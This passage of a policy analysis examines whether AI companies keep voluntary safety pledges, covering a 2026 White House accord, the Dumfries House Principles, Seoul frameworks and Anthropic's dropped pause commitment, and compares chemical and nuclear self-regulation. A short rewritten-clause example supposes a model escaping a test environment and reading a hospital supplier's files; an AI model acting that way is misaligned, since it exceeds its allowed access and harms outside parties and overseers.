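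The board committee is supposed to receive all the important information, through reports from the teams running the controls and from internal and external auditors. But the committee is part of the company, so if an auditor told it that the controls were failing and it did nothing, the public might never find out. The committee's independence also means less in some companies than in others. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta and can therefore decide who sits on its board.

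The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, without fixing how often.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but like other pledges it has no legal force. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. Trump told reporters that if people used frontier models for harm, "we are going to nab them", and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Those agencies pursue crimes and threats to national security, so they would have no reason to act against a company whose board committee never met. Duball also noted that Trump did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which handles deceptive business practices.

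### The deadlines set in December

The September text had no dates. On 3 December 2026, the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The right-hand column of this table adds what an outsider could check.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
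|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company or the auditor confirms a contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the announcement appears, and what is in it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
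| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | Little, and the duty is only to aim |
| No date | Auditors finish their work | Nothing |

The roadmap is the most useful item for outsiders, because the companies have to announce it. If the roadmaps contain specific controls and dates, they will do for the accord what safety frameworks did for the Seoul commitments. The board meeting is the weakest item. According to the White House statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tries and fails to schedule the meeting will still have kept its promise.

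The lack of a deadline for the auditors' findings matters more, because a company could hire a firm on 31 December, receive no findings in 2027 and still have met every deadline. The auditors are also due to start before the minimum standards for controls have to exist, so at first they may have no agreed standards to audit against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, and may have to do so without any audit findings.

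Reports differ on how firm the dates are. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls them "binding deadlines" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which is more accurate given that there is no known penalty.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the American deadlines appeared, King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark the publication of the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence. The principles are named after the Scottish estate where the king had met AI leaders in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, then developed the text through confidential talks.

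*King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the ten principles in the five-page document. Among other things, the principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for developers to be cautious at the frontier, and for no person, company or country to gain unchecked power through AI. They also call for systems to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for AI to create good jobs and widen access to education, but they attach no date or threshold to any of these aims.

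One principle is more specific. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as keeping humans responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences. Faisal says, for example, that a human must make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom. An outsider could sometimes spot a breach, for instance if an insurer's software refused to pay for an operation and no employee had looked at the case. But the insurer would have chosen to leave that decision to software, and the principles came out of talks with the companies that build the models, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to stop selling to the insurer.

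It is unclear whether any company has signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but Faisal reports that the document has no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) is the publisher's own account, so it is probably more reliable. It mentions contributors to the principles, including participants from these companies and Amazon, but no signatories. It also quotes George Osborne of OpenAI, who "welcomes" the principles but does not commit to following them.

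The foundation wants to offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, and does not claim to have written rules. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text but thought engineers now had to put it into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by testing and monitoring systems as they change. Until someone does that work, the principles may influence debate, but nobody can use them to show that a company has broken its word.

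### Speed against enforcement

Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that they are faster than law and easier to change. The accord provides some evidence for this, since its signatories had dates for most of its terms about nine weeks after signing. A formal standard can take three years, and Congress had reached an impasse on AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force. A detailed statute might become obsolete too.

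Trump also argued that frontier models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. Zuckerberg more modestly called the accord "a start".

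Critics reply that companies will break a promise that carries no penalty when keeping it becomes expensive. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans. A Newsweek commentary summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026) mocked the idea of relying on morality in corporate boardrooms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reduced the terms of the accord to "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

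The supporters are right about speed, and the accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. But speed does not explain the gaps in the text. A date for the first audit report would have added one line to the December statement and required no act of Congress. The argument from complexity is also hard to reconcile with the accord's terms, since the companies have agreed to let outside auditors in.

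The accord's vague wording is a separate problem from its lack of penalties, and critics who focus on penalties overlook the wording. Even if Congress made the accord law word for word, a court would struggle to decide whether a company had monitored its models enough. Companies could fix the wording themselves.

### Rewriting a clause so that it can be checked

One of the accord's commitments is that companies should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A version that outsiders could check might read as follows, with invented wording and numbers.

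> From 1 March 2027, the company will record every connection that a model makes from a test environment to a computer outside it. If a model gains access to a system without the owner's written permission, the company will notify the owner within 72 hours of discovering this and publish an account of the incident within 30 days. Every three months it will publish the number of such incidents, even if it is zero.

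The wording replaces "unintended" with a test of whether the owner gave written permission, so the company's intent does not matter. The company must report even a single incident to both the owner and the public, each by a set date.

Suppose a model gets out of a test on 10 March and reads files belonging to a hospital supplier. The company discovers this at noon on 12 March, so it has until noon on 15 March to tell the supplier and until 11 April to publish an account. If the supplier traces the intrusion to the company on its own and asks about it on 13 March, the company can no longer claim ignorance. If the company has published nothing by mid-April, or if its next quarterly figure is zero, the supplier can show that the company broke its promise.

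The accord's wording aims to prevent break-ins, which no company can guarantee. The rewritten clause instead requires honest reporting after a break-in, which any company can do. A company could keep both. It would also be harder to persuade companies to sign the rewritten version, because one with good monitoring would find and publish more incidents than a careless rival and might look worse for it. The clause still relies on the company to discover the incident and admit it. If the model left no trace that the supplier could find, only someone with access to the company's own records could check whether a report of zero incidents was true.

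## Whether AI companies have kept their promises

AI companies have a better record of publishing documents than of keeping promises that outsiders cannot check. Researchers can establish what companies published by checking whether the documents are online. They know much less about what companies did internally, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. They know least about whether companies would have acted differently without signing the pledges.

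### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed measurement covers the eight White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They split the commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording. A company got one point for an indicator if material it had published about itself by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and no points otherwise. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

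The pledge is vaguely worded, so Wang and colleagues had to supply some criteria of their own. For example, one commitment is to "empowering trust and safety teams", but the pledge doesn't explain what that involves. They gave a company the point if it named such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met this criterion.

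The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership helped some of them earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point in 30 explains little of the gap.

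Companies did worst on protecting model weights, whichever of the two averages Wang and colleagues give for this commitment is used, 17% or 22.9%. The averages differ because the paper lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points but gives it all three points in the detailed results.

A company can score zero on a commitment it has kept if it has not published evidence of doing so. OpenAI, for example, got no point for a programme to detect insider threats because the researchers found no adequate public document about one. A company may have good reasons to keep such a programme secret, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required it to publish anything about its conduct. Some signatories also hardly develop any models of their own, so they have few model weights to protect.

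High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and records of origin, but half of them made no audio or image models and got most of these points by default. The eight that made such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something contradictory elsewhere. For example, Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

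Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing a pledge, explaining what they did about each commitment. Anthropic already keeps a web page that does roughly this. Such reports would at least help readers distinguish companies that had done nothing from those that had acted but not said so.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories shortly afterwards. Ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, and six of the ten got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, used the same data and counted six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short.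 "Fully" is generous, since the Midas Project's highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and it found all the risk thresholds vague.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts published safety frameworks but does not grade them. It listed twelve in March 2025. Two were from Magic and Nvidia, which had signed after the summit, so ten of the original 16 companies had published a framework by then.

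The number has not grown since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, still listed twelve companies with policies, out of what were by then 20 signatories. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running tracker, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu have published no framework. IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

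A company could also publish a framework but leave out the Seoul promise to stop if a model proved too dangerous. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had neither, and only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on much more than their pledges. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it gathered evidence on nine developers under 37 indicators and sent each a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in up to six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. They used absolute standards, so every company could in principle have got an A. Each expert decided how much weight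 to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Published a safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | No | Yes |
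| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | No |

A company can get a bad grade without having broken a promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, did not sign the Seoul commitments. The indicators include safety benchmarks, military work, whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Companies without a framework still got some credit for having signed safety commitments, so Mistral gained from a pledge that it had not kept.

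Mistral objected to its grade in Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), arguing that the institute's approach penalises open models, because businesses that use Mistral's models can adapt them and add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk in itself. The first argument has some merit where the experts graded safeguards that a customer can add or remove. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no framework, since Meta published one while also releasing open models.

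Axios also pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its experts share those worries. Their views may well have lowered the grades, especially for existential safety, where no company got more than a D+. They are less likely to have affected findings that anyone can check, such as which companies have a framework. A bigger weakness, which the institute admits, is that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth.

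### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this violated Google's commitments to the US government and at an international summit. On 16 April Google published a six-page model card, a document that describes a model's limitations and safety performance. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the card "meager". According to Dataconomy (2025), AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said it gave too little information for anyone to verify Google's safety commitments.

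Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It had released the model first as an experimental version and then as a preview, and it promised a longer technical report once the final version was available to everyone. That report appeared in late June. Google also said it had tested the model before release.

In the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised regular extra reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May it had replaced that sentence in the introduction with a note that it might update the card from time to time, for instance with new evaluations.

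In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. According to Fortune, Google replied that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks" and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model it released in March. But Google had reportedly given the institute access only after the release. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, says that the model card published in April at first mentioned no outside testing. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April, but the reports it published up to June did not name them or state whether governments had taken part.

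The White House pledge set no deadline for reports, so Google can argue that a late one still counts. It would struggle to argue that the pledge did not cover this model, because it advertised the model as its most capable yet and ahead on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". If a company can defend a late report by calling the model "experimental", it can let the public use the model for three months before explaining how safe it is.

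Google's conduct is harder to defend under the Seoul pledge, which calls for companies to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks. Google could have given that explanation in a sentence. None of the critics showed that Google had skipped its own safety tests, but with so little published, they could hardly have known whether it had.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

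Anthropic changed one of its promises before it came due. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework. It required stricter safeguards if a model crossed a set level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer quotes the policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if those safeguards are not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

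Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- The capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety was not coming soon.
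- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Competition was the reason for all this. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding.

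Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were at first rather negative about the policy but became more positive after reading it closely. They point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the October 2024 version also let it do so if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could mean a costly pause. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that dropping the pause makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" in its risk reports.

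The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped relying on such promises from AI developers. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first among the nine developers in July 2026 but urged it to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments.

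Nobody has shown that Anthropic broke its policy by training or releasing a model that the policy at the time required it to hold back. Anthropic had also always planned to revise the policy as models improved. But a commitment to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic dropped the commitment when it could foresee that pausing would become expensive. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed and cannot amend alone. Under that pledge, Anthropic is still committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its own threshold.

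The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to adjust safety requirements according to what competitors do. The four companies are among the six whose frameworks had contained conditions for halting both development and deployment. One of the institute's experts thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

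Anthropic put three more versions of its policy into effect between early April and late May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists another, version 3.4. Such frequent revision also means that anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its word about a particular model has to establish which version applied at the time.

### What companies did internally

Even a stable framework may be too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, gave low scores but allowed that this might be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it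 had kept its word.

Even when a commitment is clear, outsiders usually lack the access they would need to check whether a company has kept it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments are scarce because most frameworks are new, little information is public and there are no standardised external audits. There are exceptions, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic with access to internal data, but the public mostly has to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

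Some of those disclosures are unflattering, which makes them more believable. OpenAI indicated to the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, so OpenAI's openness made it look worse than rivals that may have done the same. The institute's experts also found that no company had run controlled trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause harm, but they would have missed any unpublished trial, just as Wang and colleagues would have missed an undisclosed insider-threat programme.

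### Whether the pledges changed anything

The best evidence that a pledge changed behaviour is the timing of the safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the twelve or so frameworks in 2025. METR had already counted twelve by that March. At least seven companies must therefore have published in the first three months of the year, around the pledge's February deadline, and no new company appears to have done so since. That pattern is hard to explain without the deadline. The EU was also drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which probably gave companies another reason to write a framework, but this does not explain why so many published at once and no others appear to have followed.

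Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot explain why they adopted them. Anthropic says its own policy encouraged the other two, which adopted similar ones within months. The timing fits, but Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence. It also says the policy led it to build better filters, activated in May 2025, against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is plausible because the policy made such safeguards a condition of releasing certain models, but outsiders cannot know whether Anthropic would have built them anyway.

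There is much less evidence about the White House commitments. Every company that Wang and colleagues scored had reported what its models could do, but companies advertise their models' abilities with or without a pledge. Many of the companies that scored well on watermarking follow the C2PA standard, and the group behind that standard was formed in 2021, before the commitments existed. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

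If Wang and colleagues are right, the White House pledge mostly attracted companies that were already doing much of what they promised. Testing this would require the signatories' scores from before July 2023 and a comparison with similar companies that never signed, and the researchers had neither.

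## Why firms comply or free-ride, and what other industries show

If every AI company tested its models carefully, all of them would benefit from the public's trust. But each company could save money by testing less and relying on the others to maintain the industry's reputation. Chemical companies and nuclear power operators faced the same temptation after disasters in the 1970s and 1980s. Both industries responded by regulating themselves, with different results.

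### A small model of compliance

Suppose a consortium requires its members to run an expensive safety test before every release. A member that shirks, by skipping the test, saves an amount c. The consortium catches it with probability p, and the member then loses the benefit of membership, b, and pays a fine, f. A member that cares only about money will run the test if

c ≤ p(b + f)

In other words, it complies if the saving is no larger than the loss it can expect from shirking.

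In an invented example with no fine, a member saves c = $10 million by skipping the test and loses b = $30 million if caught. If the consortium catches one shirker in ten, the expected loss is 0.1 × $30 million = $3 million, which is less than the member saves, so it shirks. If the consortium catches one in two, the expected loss is $15 million and the member complies. Compliance becomes the better choice once the consortium catches more than one shirker in three.

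A fine can make up for weak checking, but it may have to be very large. If the consortium catches only one shirker in ten, the fine would have to be 70, and if it never catches anyone, no fine is large enough.

The benefit of membership, b, may also depend on how many other members comply, because customers and governments have little reason to trust a group that mostly ignores its own rules. Suppose b = 40q, where q is the share of members that comply, and the consortium catches half of all shirkers. The saving from shirking is still 10.

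| Share that complies (q) | Benefit of membership (b) | Expected loss without a fine | Expected loss with a fine of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 75% | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 40% | 16 | 8 | 18 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Without a fine, the outcome depends on whether at least half the members comply. At 40% compliance, shirking saves a member 10 and has an expected loss of only 8, so some of the remaining compliers stop. Membership then becomes worth even less, and more members stop until nobody complies. At 60%, the expected loss is 12, so shirkers have a reason to start complying. A fine of 20 prevents the collapse because it raises the expected loss from shirking to at least 10, whatever the other members do.

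The simplified model assumes that all members are alike, know the numbers and decide only on expected cost. It also assumes that each is too small to affect q alone and that the consortium never punishes an innocent member. Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the consortium punishes every shirker it catches. If it catches half of them but expels only one in five of those, the real probability of punishment is 0.1, and shirking again has the lower expected cost. None of the four main AI consortia is known to have expelled anyone.

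### Shared reputation and clubs

The benefit b can come from two sources, which affect differently whether companies join and comply. One is the industry's reputation. King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that companies share a "reputation commons", like a fishery that every boat can deplete. If outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, they blame the whole industry for one company's accident. The careless company keeps everything it saved on safety but bears only part of the damage.

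*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured how 92 accidents in the US chemical industry between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over the following five days. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. After Bhopal, the loss rose to about 1.1%. It became negligible once the industry had set up a self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, in 1989.

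Barnett and King tested whether investors had simply forgotten about Bhopal, which would make the timing a coincidence, and found no significant effect of the time that had passed. They also found that the improvement came from accidents at member companies, which no longer hurt the rest of the industry as much, but that non-members gained as much from this as members did.

That is a problem for a consortium, because a company can benefit from a shared reputation without joining. Economists call such a company a free rider. Unlike a shirking member, it never promised anything and cannot be expelled. Expulsion also becomes a weaker threat to members. If half of the benefit in the model also reached outsiders, an expelled member would lose only 20, so shirking and complying would cost a member the same even if everyone else complied.

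The second source is a benefit that only members get. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Members can share a club's benefits without using them up, and the club can exclude outsiders. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, identify the club's good name as the main benefit. A company could cut its pollution alone, but joining also gives it a label that customers and regulators recognise.

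Responsible Care seems to have offered companies both shared benefits and benefits reserved for members. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data on chemical companies to test why they took part. The results better fit the explanation that companies wanted to keep a generally useful programme alive than the explanation that they wanted something only members could have. However, Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections by the US workplace safety agency, and possibly more lenient ones. Fewer inspections give companies a reason to join, but they also leave the public less protected because members who break the rules are less likely to be caught.

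### Responsible Care without outside checks

The US chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required all members to adopt Responsible Care. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but decided how much and how. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Today's AI safety frameworks work in much the same way.

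One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently broke the rules, but it expelled none for doing so in the programme's first decade.

There were serious arguments that the programme would work without penalties. Chief executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, managers might come to accept the codes as normal good practice, and engineers from the best companies could teach the others how to cut pollution cheaply. The opposing argument was that heavy polluters would join to improve their image (adverse selection) and that members would make less effort once they had the protection of the programme's name (moral hazard).

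King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested these arguments on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database to which US plants must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

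Companies were more likely to be members of the programme if they polluted more than expected or were in dirtier parts of the industry. Large and well-known companies also joined more often, which fits the idea that they had the most to lose from a bad shared reputation. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but this result is less certain because it stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They found no sign in any version of the analysis that membership had sped up improvement.

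The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, but the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably didn't cause the fall. Without that comparison, a trade association could have credited self-regulation.

This comparison can still mislead if companies join because they find pollution unusually hard to cut, since such members would improve slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias in a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used conditions at a company's other plants. In an earlier draft, they give the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join Responsible Care, but would not directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. If the Louisiana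 plant's pollution also changes, membership is a plausible cause. The method fails if Dow installs cleaner technology developed in New Jersey at the Louisiana plant.

In the published study, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. For comparison, pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year. The draft, which used a smaller sample, found no average effect on pollution per employee and increases of 7% to 9% in some versions of the analysis, so the exact size of the harm is uncertain. Neither the draft nor the published study supports the claim that Responsible Care made its members cleaner.

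The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, but even on that estimate the programme saved $180 million a year.

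So a programme without outside audits or expulsions may have failed on pollution and succeeded on accidents. A possible reason, based on the model, is that an explosion is hard to hide and costs the company money whether or not the trade association does anything. Barnett and King found that a company's share price fell by about 1.4% after an average accident in their sample. Companies had their own reasons to use good advice on preventing accidents, while much of the harm from routine emissions fell on other people. If the same holds for AI, companies may follow voluntary advice on preventing a public embarrassment, such as a chatbot that insults customers, more readily than advice on dangers that rarely show up in ordinary use.

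### Expulsion and outside certification

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes how Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes, using more than 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In at least one programme the more polluting companies tended to join, and in another the cleaner ones did. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

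Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, and Lenox presents that explanation as speculation. An industry with cleaner companies might also find it easier to expel the occasional bad one. Still, the pattern matches the model's prediction, since a company that intends to shirk gains less from a programme that might publicly expel it. Expulsion matters more because competitors that fine each other can run into problems under competition law, unless their industry body works under a public regulator, as FINRA does for US brokers.

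In the chemical industry, the American Chemistry Council announced a move to outside certification in 2002 and made it mandatory from 2005. Accredited auditors had to examine each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years, according to an early version of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

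In the model, better checking should improve behaviour. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared the emissions of 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect either. These results do not rule out a small improvement, but they are evidence against expecting an outside auditor to fix a weak programme.

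One likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A company could therefore keep its certificate while polluting as much as before, as long as its paperwork and procedures were in order. By 2002, laws and regulations also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for certification to add. Companies that choose and pay their auditors may also get lenient ones, as researchers found in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

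Auditing a management system sometimes helps, though. ISO 14001, a formal environmental management standard, works similarly and also requires outside audits. Prakash and Potoski found that companies certified to it pollute less on average and comply better with government regulations. This may be because companies choose ISO 14001 knowing that they will be audited, whereas chemical companies had to accept audits to stay in a trade association that they had joined for other reasons, such as lobbying. The nearest equivalent for AI is an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the chemical industry's experience is another reason not to treat one as evidence that a model is safe.

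### Nuclear power's inspectors

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its founding chairman said the accident had made each operator "a hostage of each other licensee". The public would blame the whole industry for another accident, and regulators might close plants whose operators had done nothing wrong.

INPO inspects its members' plants with teams that include experienced staff from other operators. They watch people at work, examine records and question managers. An engineer who runs a similar reactor often knows where people cut corners, so shirkers are much more likely to be caught than under Responsible Care, where companies assessed themselves. The inspections are still not independent verification, because INPO belongs to the industry it inspects.

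INPO rates each plant after inspecting it. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it shares them with the operator's leadership, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. A poor rating embarrasses them in front of the few people whose professional opinion they may value most. It can also raise the operator's insurance premium, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's assessments. A higher premium acts like a fine that rises with the risk, so INPO isn't limited to doing nothing or expelling an operator.

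Confidentiality probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes to the inspectors. But people living near a plant can't see its rating, so they have to trust INPO or the government to act on a bad one.

The government's role is to act when peer pressure fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in the 1990s, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignored INPO risked an NRC shutdown as well as the disapproval of its peers.

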